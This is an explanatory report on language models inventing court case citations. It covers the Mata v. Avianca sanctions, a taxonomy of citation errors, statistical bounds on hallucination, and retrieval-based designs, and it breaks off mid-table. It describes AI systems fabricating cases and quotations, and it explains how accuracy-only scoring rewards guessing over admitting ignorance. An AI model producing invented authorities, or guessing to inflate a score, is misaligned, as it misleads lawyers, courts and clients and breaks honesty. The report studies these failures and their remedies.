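# Fabricated Case Citations from Language Models: Open-World Generation and Closed-Set Retrieval Compared

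## What a case citation does, and two ways a program can supply one

A case citation gives the name of a decided court case and a reference that locates it, such as a volume and page in a printed series of law reports or a number that the court gave its judgment. Lawyers and judges cite cases, as they do statutes, as authority for their statements of law, which means they rely on them to show that the law is as they say. Since at least 2023, people have filed court papers containing citations that language models wrote, and some of those citations are to cases that no court ever decided. A language model can write a citation the way it writes any other text. A program can instead pick one from a fixed database of real cases, which ensures that the case exists, though it may still be the wrong case for the point.

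Courts in common-law countries such as the United States, England and Australia make law partly by deciding cases, and most of their judges have to follow earlier decisions. *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction* (Han, Burgess and Shareghi, 2024) describes how a judge states a rule and then cites a source for it, often a prior decision. The citation helps settle the legal question and shows that the judge is following precedent rather than inventing law. The number of citations per case in Australia's highest court, the High Court, rose tenfold between 1920 and 1996, according to the foreword of the Melbourne University Law Review's *Australian Guide to Legal Citation*.

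According to Han and colleagues, a citation has to let the reader find and check the case, and it has to show how much weight the case carries. A ruling from a higher court in the same system binds a judge, while a ruling from elsewhere can only persuade. In legal argument, the case must also support the sentence it is cited for, and the form of a citation doesn't guarantee that it does.

### The parts of a citation

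Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what lawyers vouch for when they sign court papers. In his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel wrote that a court may punish a lawyer under this rule for making frivolous legal arguments, and he cited *Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East*, 732 F.3d 104, 108 (2d Cir. 2013). The table shows the parts of the *Muhammad* citation beside those of an Australian one, *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* [2004] NSWCA 341.

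| Part | US citation | Australian citation |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East* | *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* |
| Locator | 732 F.3d 104: volume 732 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where the case starts on page 104 | 341: the number the court gave the judgment in that year |
| Pinpoint | 108: the page that supports the point | none here; it would be a paragraph number, such as [25] |
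| Court | 2d Cir.: the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states | NSWCA: the New South Wales Court of Appeal |
| Year | 2013 | [2004], in square brackets |

The pinpoint (US lawyers say "pincite") is the exact page or paragraph a writer relies on. Australian pinpoints use paragraphs because court-assigned citations have no page numbers, according to a guide from UTS Library in Sydney. Many American decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by the number a commercial database gave them. For example, "2019 WL 1396975" is a document number in Westlaw, one of the two large subscription services.

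Australians call the court-assigned form a medium neutral citation because it stays the same whoever publishes the judgment, according to The Library Bulletin's *Medium neutral citations* (2019). The High Court adopted the form in January 1998 and the Federal Court a year later, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Australian Official Report Series and Neutral Citations*. The same list warns that AustLII, a free legal website, has given some earlier decisions numbers that look official but are not. A judgment may also have more than one correct citation. The Supreme Court of New South Wales accepts the neutral citation in argument, but asks lawyers to add the printed report as far as possible when an authorized series has published the case. Anyone scoring a program's citations therefore has to accept both formats, or some correct answers will be marked wrong.

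Much of a citation is usefully redundant. When Goldberg listed the authorities for a Federal Court judgment in *Szencorp Pty Ltd v Clean Energy Council Limited*, the list misspelled Leichhardt as "Leichardt", but the number still leads to the right case. Using the name to check the number matters more, because an invented number can easily match a real case. In mid-November 2026, the official site NSW Caselaw listed new Court of Appeal judgments numbered 244, 245 and 246 for the year, so an invented citation to that court with any lower number would almost certainly lead to a real judgment. An invented page number in a printed reporter is just as likely to fall within a real case. A citation that leads to a real case therefore proves little unless the name of that case matches the name cited.

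### Predicting the missing case

To test whether a program can supply the right citation, researchers remove the citation from a passage of a real judgment and ask the program to name the case. They call this task legal citation prediction. Han and colleagues built a large set of such tests, the AusLaw Citation Benchmark, from New South Wales judgments. Each test passage is the sentence that held the citation and the sentence before it.

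We can use one of their examples throughout. The passage is an instruction to distinguish between "a genuine offer of compromise and a demand to capitulate", followed by a reference to the discussion in a case. The researchers blanked out the case's citation, and the correct answer is *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* [2004] NSWCA 341.

Understanding the passage requires some legal background. The losing side in an Australian lawsuit normally pays part of the winner's legal costs. A party that offered to settle, and then did at least as well in court as its offer, can ask for a more generous costs order, but only if the offer was a real compromise and the other side refused it unreasonably. The difficult case is the "walk-away" offer, in which a party proposes that its opponent drop the claim and each side pay its own costs. In *Leichhardt* the Court of Appeal accepted that such an offer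 can be a genuine compromise, depending on the circumstances. The passage doesn't contain any of the words "costs", "council" or "walk-away", so a program has to know or find what the case is about.

*Leichhardt* is not the only case on the question. In *Townsend v Townsend (No 2)* [2001] NSWCA 145 and *Herning v GWS Machinery Pty Ltd (No 2)* [2005] NSWCA 375, the same court held that walk-away offers were not genuine compromises. Goldberg's list labels all three decisions "applied", which means the judge used the case's rule. Other entries have the weaker labels "considered" or "cited". A lawyer who filled the blank with *Herning* could defend the choice, but the benchmark would mark it wrong because it counts only the case this judge cited there as correct.

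Even that is sometimes unreliable. Han and colleagues print a sample entry that attributes a remark about tree roots and the state's Trees Act to *Leichhardt*, but the remark comes from a 2011 decision of the Land and Environment Court, [2011] NSWLEC 29. One bad entry is weak evidence about the other 55,000, but a program could lose marks on such an entry for giving the correct case.

LegalBench, a collaborative collection of legal reasoning tests for language models, includes an American version of the task. In *citation_prediction_open*, Livermore and Rockmore give the model a legal statement and ask it to name the case that best supports it. The correct answer is the case that a federal court cited. They took 55 sentences from federal appeals court opinions published after January 1, 2023. To narrow the choice, they kept only sentences that cite a single opinion and consist at least partly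 of quotation, since a quotation usually has one source, while a general proposition may have dozens. They also recorded which appeals court wrote each sentence, because courts prefer to cite their own decisions.

The model in this task gets no list of candidates and may answer with anything. It supplies only a case name, which makes grading simple but means the task cannot detect a false reference attached to a real name. Livermore and Rockmore expected the task to reveal less about models trained on text from 2023, as all current models are, but anyone can rebuild it from newer opinions.

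### Open-world generation and closed-set retrieval

Han and colleagues divide the task into an Open World setting, where the program's answer is unrestricted, and a Closed World setting, where the answer must come from the 18,677 citations in their database. This report uses two corresponding terms. In open-world generation, a system may output any string as a citation, whether or not such a case exists. In closed-set retrieval, it may output only a case from a fixed collection.

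For the passage about compromise and capitulation, a model that generates freely might write the *Leichhardt* citation exactly. It might also write the right name with the wrong number, or name two parties who never met in court. A closed-set system compares the passage with each entry in its collection and returns the closest. It might return *Herning* or an irrelevant contracts case, but it cannot return a case outside the collection. If the collection lacks *Leichhardt*, every answer the system can give is wrong. The share of correct answers that the collection contains is called its coverage, and no closed-set system can score above it.

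The usual scores are accuracy@1, how often the system's first answer is the right case, and accuracy@5, how often the right case is among its first five answers. *Legal Citation Prediction with LLMs* tests both settings on the same passages, and the abstract of the journal version (Han, Burgess and Shareghi, 2026) reports that even the best systems fell about 40% short.

The term "closed-set," which describes what a system may output, is easily confused with "closed-book," which describes what a model may read. In a closed-book test, the model gets no documents and answers from memory. Its output is still open-world because it can write any citation. LegalBench's task is both closed-book and open-world.

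A model's access to documents and the limits on its output can vary separately. Many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches documents and a model then writes an answer with those documents as input. Unless something else restricts its wording, the model can still write a citation that appears in none of the documents. Its output is therefore open-world too, even if the product advertises a database of real cases.

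### *Mata v. Avianca* and the kinds of error

The danger of open-world output became widely known through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the result on March 1 without checking the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find several either and ordered copies, and the two lawyers filed excerpts that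 ChatGPT had generated. In a May 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel called this "an unprecedented circumstance" and identified six apparently bogus decisions. The leading one was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that the court had seen no party named Varghese since at least 2010. In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers write to each judge named as an author of a fake decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and found bad faith largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

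The circumstance is no longer unprecedented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and sort the errors they found into types. The list below uses this report's names for those types and adds two that their scheme leaves out, overruled and omitted authorities. Several examples come from the sham *Varghese* opinion, whose own citations Castel looked up.

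- Fabricated: the citation matches no real case. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), is one; that page falls inside an unrelated decision.
- Mismatched: the name and the reference belong to different cases. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but the *Varghese* text placed it at 516 F.3d 1237, inside *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*.
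- Wrong pinpoint: the case is right and the page is not. Liu and colleagues give the example of a writer who cites page 511 of a volume for something on page 514.
- False quotation: the quoted words do not appear in the case. *Varghese* quoted *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real decision, for a sentence about the Montreal Convention that it does not contain.
- Misgrounded: the case is real but does not support the point. *Varghese* cited *In re Rimstat* on bankruptcy; the part of the law that *Rimstat* deals with is the punishment of lawyers for misconduct.
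- Overruled: the case once supported the point, but a later decision has undone it. Castel mentions a lawyer whom a judge admonished in 1993 for relying on a single decision without disclosing that a higher court had vacated it.
- Omitted: the answer leaves out a case that the point needs. An account of walk-away offers that cites *Townsend* and *Herning* and never mentions *Leichhardt* would mislead a client.

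Authorities can also weaken without being overruled. A note on costs from the District Court of New South Wales cites *Leichhardt* for the principle that courts should award the higher scale of costs only in exceptional circumstances, then adds that this "appears to be changing", citing a 2008 decision. So a citation to *Leichhardt* can be sound for the point about compromise but doubtful for the point about exceptional circumstances.

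One citation can contain several of these errors, and some take more work to catch than others. Looking up the reference usually exposes a fabricated or mismatched citation. Schwartz knew of free websites for looking up cases, and he admitted that he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. Catching a false quotation requires opening the case, and catching a misgrounded citation requires reading it to see whether it supports the point. A lawyer has to look at other cases to notice that an authority has been overruled or omitted.

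Studies differ in which citation errors they count as hallucinations. When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations in legal drafts, they counted fabricated and mismatched citations but not real cases cited for the wrong point, so they describe their figure as a lower bound. A study that also counts these misgrounded citations can report a much higher rate for the same text.

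## Why a model that writes freely invents cases

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole citation is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The software does not check at any step whether the case exists.

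The passage about a genuine offer of compromise breaks off where the judge cited *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* [2004] NSWCA 341. To continue it, a model has to write a case name, a year in square brackets, a court code and a number. It learns most of this pattern well in training because Australian judgments repeat it so often. For example, a number almost always follows "[2004] NSWCA". The model will therefore produce a well-formed citation whether or not it has learned the right number. That number depends on the case, and the model can supply it reliably only if it retained some association between the number and the case name from training.

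Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Anyone who has learned arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together. No rule leads from the name *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* to the number 341 in its citation. Tests on academic references fit this distinction. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews these tests and reports that, when the cited work is real, models get the title right more often than any other part of the reference, while every model makes errors in volume and page numbers. One of the reviewed studies, Niimi (2025), found that accuracy rises with the cited paper's citation count.

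### A worked example

Suppose a model is about to cite *Muhammad v. Walmart Stores East*, 732 F.3d 104 and, for illustration, that it writes the right name with probability 0.6, the right volume with probability 0.5 if the name is right, and the right page with probability 0.4 if both are right.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name, volume and page all right | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 12% |
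| Name and volume right, page wrong | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Name right, volume wrong | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Name wrong | 0.4 | 40% |

The model has a fair memory of each part, and the citation still comes out wrong about seven times in eight. (Some of the wrong names will belong to other real cases with correct references, so 88% would not be the fabrication rate even here.)

The software can also take the most probable token every time instead of picking at random. If the right volume and page are each more probable than any alternative, this produces the correct citation on every run. It doesn't help when the model has no useful memory of the page. The probability then spreads thinly over the thousand or more pages of a volume, and the leading candidate may have a probability of 1% and be wrong. The software writes it anyway, unless a continuation such as "I can't recall the page" has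 a high probability. Judicial opinions don't contain such retractions, and Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to produce one when its training text contains none.

Some researchers blame generating text one token at a time, since the first few words can commit a model to a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so the procedure is not a statistical cause of error. It may still matter in practice because real models have computational limits. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that people also produce one word at a time. On this view, the errors come from the probabilities, so a model that composed a whole citation at once would make them too.

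### What an invented reference leads to

The format of a citation affects what kind of error a wrong guess produces. An invented number in an Australian citation usually belongs to a real case. If a model produces the correct name, *Leichhardt*, and the correct year but picks a number between 1 and 341 at random, it has about a 0.3% chance of being right. Otherwise, it almost certainly produces a mismatched citation.

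An invented American citation can more easily match no case. It matches nothing if its volume number is higher than any the publisher has issued, or if its page number is beyond the end of the volume. A page within the volume usually falls inside some decision, but lawyers cite the page on which a case starts. If the decisions in a volume averaged ten pages, about nine in ten invented page numbers within it would not be starting pages. A lookup that requires a starting page would return nothing for these, while a more lenient lookup would return an unrelated case. Two studies using different lookups could therefore report different shares of fabricated and mismatched citations for models that have memorized case law equally badly.

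Models sometimes get the name wrong as well. In 2024 the Australian law firm Allens put questions about Australian law to several chatbots. Linklaters' *Australia* (2024), an article by its partner firm, highlights an answer from Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on whether intellectual property rights could stop someone from reusing a price index. Claude 2 cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways Pty Ltd* [2022] FCAFC 84, which does not exist. The citation resembles a leading English case, *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet Airline Co.* [2004] EWHC 1725 (Ch), but it has an Australian budget airline in place of the British one and a code for the Federal Court of Australia in place of the code for the English High Court. The year and number are also different.

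The output alone can't confirm how this happened, but a plausible token-by-token account is as follows. "Navitaire Inc v" begins a well-known case name. A question about Australian law makes Australian continuations more probable, and Jetstar is the nearest Australian counterpart to easyJet. After "Jetstar Airways Pty Ltd", which ends in the Australian abbreviation for a private company, an English court code would be unlikely to follow. Each piece fits the ones before it, so the finished citation looks consistent. The number 84 very probably belongs to a real 2022 judgment between other parties.

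Linklaters describes a broader "infection" of answers about smaller countries by the law of larger ones, with many responses citing British and European authorities for Australian questions. It also doubts that the real *Navitaire* decision, which was mostly about software copyright, had any bearing on a price index. Correcting the citation would then have replaced a fabricated authority with a misgrounded one. Claude 2 is now outdated, as are the models Allens used when it repeated the test in 2025, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

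### Kalai and Vempala's lower bound

Kalai and Vempala ask how often a model must state falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors. Their answer depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in real text.

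Their proof uses the word "factoid" for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. It assumes that:

- each training document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training text is true;
- the documents are independent draws from a source that does not change;
- false factoids vastly outnumber true ones;
- nothing in the training text helps to tell the true factoids that it leaves out from the false ones;
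- the model writes without a prompt.

Some true facts never appeared in the training text but would make up a certain share of any new text from the same source. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. A calibrated model must devote about the same share of its output to statements that were not in the training text. It has no way to pick out the true ones, and the false ones far outnumber them, so nearly all of that share is false. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate close to the missing mass.

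We can't observe the missing mass directly, but we can estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If we remove one observation, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appeared once. The estimate is therefore the fraction of observations that would have been new, given all the others.

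Putting these together gives the simplest form of the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability for *n* training documents:

false share of output ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√*n*

The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large. If half of all posts about what people ate for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model that generates such posts should get about half of them wrong. A fact that appears many times, such as the capital of a country, adds nothing to the bound. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be raised much in general. They construct a calibrated model that mostly repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks unseen factoids at random, and its rate of falsehoods is no higher than the share of facts seen only once.

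Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The rate of false output rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which halved the false output in some cases. These controlled simulations support the mathematics but don't establish how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

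### The estimate for Australian citations

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the theorem makes it possible to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will state falsehoods using only simple counts from its training data. Han and colleagues published the counts needed to make such an estimate for Australian case law. Their benchmark has 55,005 citations to 18,677 different cases, and 54% of those cases appear only once.

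- Cases cited once: 0.54 × 18,677 ≈ 10,086
- Good–Turing estimate: 10,086 ÷ 55,005 ≈ 18%

So the next citation drawn from the same source has about an 18% chance of being to a case outside the 18,677. Because the 54% figure is rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 18.2% to 18.5%.

The estimate wrongly assumes that the citations are independent draws from an unchanging source. A judge may cite one case three times in a single judgment, which removes it from the once-cited group although only one judge chose it. This makes 18% too low for a citation in a new judgment. Courts also keep deciding new cases that later judges will cite, which again makes the estimate too low. But Han and colleagues started with 82,530 citations and left out those whose surrounding sentences did not make clear why the judge cited the case. A case that lost one of its two citations this way became a once-cited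 case, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate also covers only New South Wales judgments citing other cases in the same database.

The 18% is not a measured fabrication rate, and it would be a mistake to expect a chatbot to invent 18% of its Australian citations. Commercial models train on far more than these sentences. A case that appears once in the benchmark also has its own published judgment, with the citation at the top, and may turn up on other legal websites, in textbooks and in law firms' newsletters. Its true count in the training text could be ten or more. The real rate may also be higher than 18%, because a model can fail to retain something that it has seen several times. (Han and colleagues found that the models they trained were much better at naming heavily cited cases than rare ones.)

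Kalai and Vempala did not think that their bound explained invented references, the most notorious kind of false output, although people often cite it for that purpose. Authors publish to be noticed, so a book or article usually appears in many places, including the author's web page, library indexes and other people's footnotes. There is then no statistical reason why a model must get the reference wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else. This is plausible, but it comes without a formula that would predict how often models invent references.

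Case law probably falls between these examples. A famous decision is like a well-known book, while an unremarkable costs ruling that one later judge cited is closer to the lunch posts, though it still has its own page on a court website.

### Judging validity and rewarding guesses

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues puts the earlier result in a more general form that covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". It compares writing a true statement with a seemingly easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are real citations and half are random false ones in the same format. Any language model can take this test. It labels an item valid if the probability that it assigns to that text exceeds a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false items. The theorem relates its score on the test to the errors it makes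 when it writes:

errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid items ÷ false items) − δ

The factor of 2 appears because real citations make up only half the test. Suppose a model fails 10% of the whole test by rejecting real citations. Those citations account for 20% of real text, so 20% of a calibrated model's output must be items that it rates as improbable. Because almost all improbable items are false, the model writes falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

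The term δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above it and the share of training text that does. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining, the first stage of training, makes δ small. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions, so ordinary training should already have made that adjustment.

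For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on errors again depends on the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use birthdays as an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong, even if the training text contains many honest admissions of ignorance. But the guarantee needs a lot of data, because the bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. With the 55,005 Australian citations, that term is about 43 percentage points, more than the whole 18%, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a model trained on them alone. With a billion examples, the term shrinks to half a percentage point.

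The *Nature* paper keeps the earlier view of references. According to the paper, few references are likely to appear only once in the training data, and fabrication results from the model's poor representation of them. The paper notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same data.

Chatbots are trained further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring practices work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. In the *Muhammad* example above, a model with a 12% chance of writing the right citation would average 0.12 points for trying and 0 for abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, trying would average 0.12 − 0.88 × 3, or about −2.5 points, so abstaining would be better. With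 that penalty, guessing would beat abstaining only when the guess was more than 75% likely to be right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong scoring. Accuracy@1, the usual score for citation prediction, has the same flaw, because an invented case and "I don't know" both earn zero.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The smaller thinking version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

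An experiment in the *Nature* paper tested four models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with one point deducted for each wrong answer. When the researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question itself, double-checking improved every model's score under every penalty they tried, including a penalty of zero.

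The experiment shows that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that prevents errors. The experiment does not measure how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from such choices. Developers also test for false statements separately, and the sharp difference between o4-mini and the GPT-5 model suggests that at least one developer was already willing to give up a little accuracy.

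### Models that abstain or search

Kalai and Vempala reject the view that invented facts are inevitable, although the title of their paper suggests it. The 2025 paper describes a trivial counterexample, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human text, as the theorem requires of an error-free system. OpenAI likewise says that false output is avoidable because models can abstain.

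The bounds therefore apply fully only to pretrained models, which hardly any lawyers use. Later training makes models less calibrated. A chart that OpenAI published in 2023 showed that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before that training and matched it less well afterward. As miscalibration grows, the guaranteed minimum rate of invention shrinks and can reach zero. It is hard to find out how much of that minimum remains for a given chatbot, because Kalai and Vempala concede that their kind of calibration, which concerns meanings instead of tokens, is intractable to measure for many models. The theorem explains why a commercial product tends to invent cases, but the actual rate has to come from tests, including tests of whether prompts can get a model to abstain.

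Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that poor calibration is not enough to make a model safe. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also state falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this if the model still innovates. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a model can avoid this only by keeping to its training data, and abstaining is one way to do that.

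Search makes a more fundamental difference because it undermines an assumption behind all these results, that the model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. A program that can look up [2022] FCAFC 84 and read the names of the parties can tell them apart. Kalai and Vempala accept this point for errors that a program can check against a source text, since it could filter them out, and they see their results as a reason to consult a database while writing. Case citations suit this remedy unusually well because courts publish their judgments so that others can find them, whereas a private person's birthday may not be published anywhere.

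Kalai and colleagues nevertheless warn that search does not fully solve the problem. Their argument about scoring also applies to models that retrieve documents. When the search finds nothing convincing, right-or-wrong scoring still favors a guess over giving no answer. This happens often in legal research, because a lawyer may ask for a decision on a narrow point that no court has ever decided. The model may then fall back on a citation from memory.

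## What a fixed collection rules out, and which errors remain

A closed-set system cannot invent a case, but it has to find the right one among thousands. Most systems search in two stages. A fast method compares the passage with every entry and keeps a short list of candidates, and a slower method then picks one.

### Searching a collection of five cases

Suppose a collection holds the three decisions on walk-away offers and two unrelated cases that Han and colleagues use in other examples. Each entry has a one-line description, invented here for illustration. The program searches an index, which lists each word with the entries that contain it. Indexing software often drops small words such as "a", "of" and "not". The last column shows how well each entry matches the passage about "a genuine offer of compromise and a demand to capitulate" according to BM25. This standard formula ranks documents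 by the words they share with a query.

| Case | Description | Words indexed | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Herning* | Costs: a walk-away offer was a demand to capitulate | 5 | 3.55 |
| *Leichhardt* | Costs: a walk-away offer can be a genuine offer of compromise | 6 | 2.49 |
| *Townsend* | Costs: a walk-away offer was not a genuine compromise | 5 | 2.46 |
| *Lindsay v Health Care Complaints Commission* | Health: mental capacity a doctor needs to practice medicine | 7 | 0 |
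| *Jinnette v R* | Sentencing: when hardship to an offender's family reduces a prison sentence | 7 | 0 |

BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the entry:

contribution = rarity × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* ÷ *A*))

rarity = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 0.5))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, *L* is the entry's length and *A* is the average entry length, which is 6. *N* is the number of entries, 5, and *n* is the number that contain the word. The settings *k* and *b* are commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. *Leichhardt* has the average length, so its formula simplifies to rarity × 2.2*f* ÷ (*f* + 1.2).

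- "Genuine" occurs once here and in two entries overall: ln(2.4) × 1 = 0.875.
- "Compromise" has the same counts: 0.875.
- "Offer" occurs twice here and in three entries overall: 0.539 × 1.375 = 0.741.

The total is 2.49. The second "offer" adds only 0.375 times as much as the first, which stops an entry from ranking first by repeating one word. *Herning* comes first because "demand" and "capitulate" occur in no other entry and so score high on rarity. *Leichhardt* scores just 0.03 more than *Townsend*, although the court reached opposite conclusions in the two cases. Keeping "not" in the index would hardly help, since BM25 would count it like any other word.

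An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, chosen by a trained model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search can then match "walk-away" with "capitulate" even though the words differ. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the passage had the embedding (4, 3) and *Leichhardt* had (3, 4), the similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If *Lindsay* had (−3, 4), its similarity to the passage would be 0. Han and colleagues used embeddings of 384 and 3,072 numbers.

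The search returns the *k* best entries, called the top-*k* list (this *k* is unrelated to the BM25 setting). A re-ranker can then choose from that list, but it cannot recover a case that the search left out. In our example, BM25 leaves *Leichhardt* out of a list of one but includes it in a list of two, so a re-ranker could still choose it from the longer list. A re-ranker reads the passage together with the candidates, so it can take account of a "not" or of a contrast between two kinds of offer. This takes too long to do for a whole collection, so Han and colleagues gave their re-ranker only five candidates.

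### Four ways to connect a model to real cases

A language model can be connected to a database of real cases in several different ways. Whether a cited case must exist depends on what the design allows the model to write.

| Design | What the model outputs | Must every cited case exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Returning an identifier | The number of an entry, for which the software prints the stored citation | Yes |
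| Constrained decoding | A citation, with every token that leads outside the collection blocked | Yes |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Free text, written after reading retrieved documents | No |
| Writing first, then looking up | Free text, which software then checks against a database | Only if the software removes every citation that fails |

A system that returns an identifier never writes the citation itself, so it can't attach the wrong number to a name. Fabricated and mismatched citations can then come only from errors in the stored data. Han and colleagues, however, trained their re-rankers to output the citation itself after reading the candidates. Such a re-ranker can write a citation that is not among the candidates, so the guarantee holds only if the software compares its output with them.

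**Constrained decoding** lets the model write the citation but limits its choice of tokens. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) used it to identify the Wikipedia article that a passage refers to. Its model, GENRE, writes the article's title one token at a time. The software stores all permitted titles in a prefix tree, where titles that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge. At each step, it allows only tokens that continue at least one title. The tree for about 6 million Wikipedia titles took up only about 600 MB.

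In a prefix tree of our five citations, the first word must be "Herning", "Leichhardt", "Townsend", "Lindsay" or "Jinnette". Once the model has written "Townsend", it can only continue with "v Townsend (No 2) [2001] NSWCA 145", so it cannot pair that case name with a different reference.

The constraint also made GENRE more accurate. Across six test sets, its average F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers, was 79.6 without constraints and 88.8 with them. Some of that gain came from short candidate lists supplied with the tests, and without those lists the score was 85.1. De Cao and colleagues could also add an entry after training just by putting its name in the tree, which would suit a collection that gains judgments every day.

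But case names are much less helpful than Wikipedia titles. A title usually describes its subject and often appears in the passage itself, while nothing in the name "Townsend" suggests a dispute about costs. A model that had never seen the case would have no reason to choose that name. Two legal retrieval systems deal with this by having the model write something more informative than a name. *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (2026) gives each article of a statute a structured identifier that includes its branch of law and rank in the legal hierarchy. In *LegalSearchLM*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) have a model write out the legally important facts of a Korean criminal case. The software permits only wording that occurs in a collection of 1.2 million cases and returns the cases that contain it.

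Kim and colleagues found that the opening words matter a great deal, because a model that starts with a date or a place can then retrieve only cases that mention it. They therefore trained their model to start with legally informative words. On average, 68% of its first five results involved the same type of crime as the query, compared with 51% for BM25 and 62% for the best embedding model they tested. On a stricter test that also compared details such as the scale of the offense, it scored 35% and BM25 scored 34%. Every result was a real case, but almost a third of the first five involved the wrong type of crime.

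Blocking tokens can also distort the model's output. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, give the example of a shop that stocks "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". A customer asks for soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer", which has a probability of 0.6 because "shoes" is likely to follow. The software then blocks "shoes", so the model can only produce "soccer gloves".

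| Product | Probability without blocking | Probability with blocking |
|---|---|---|
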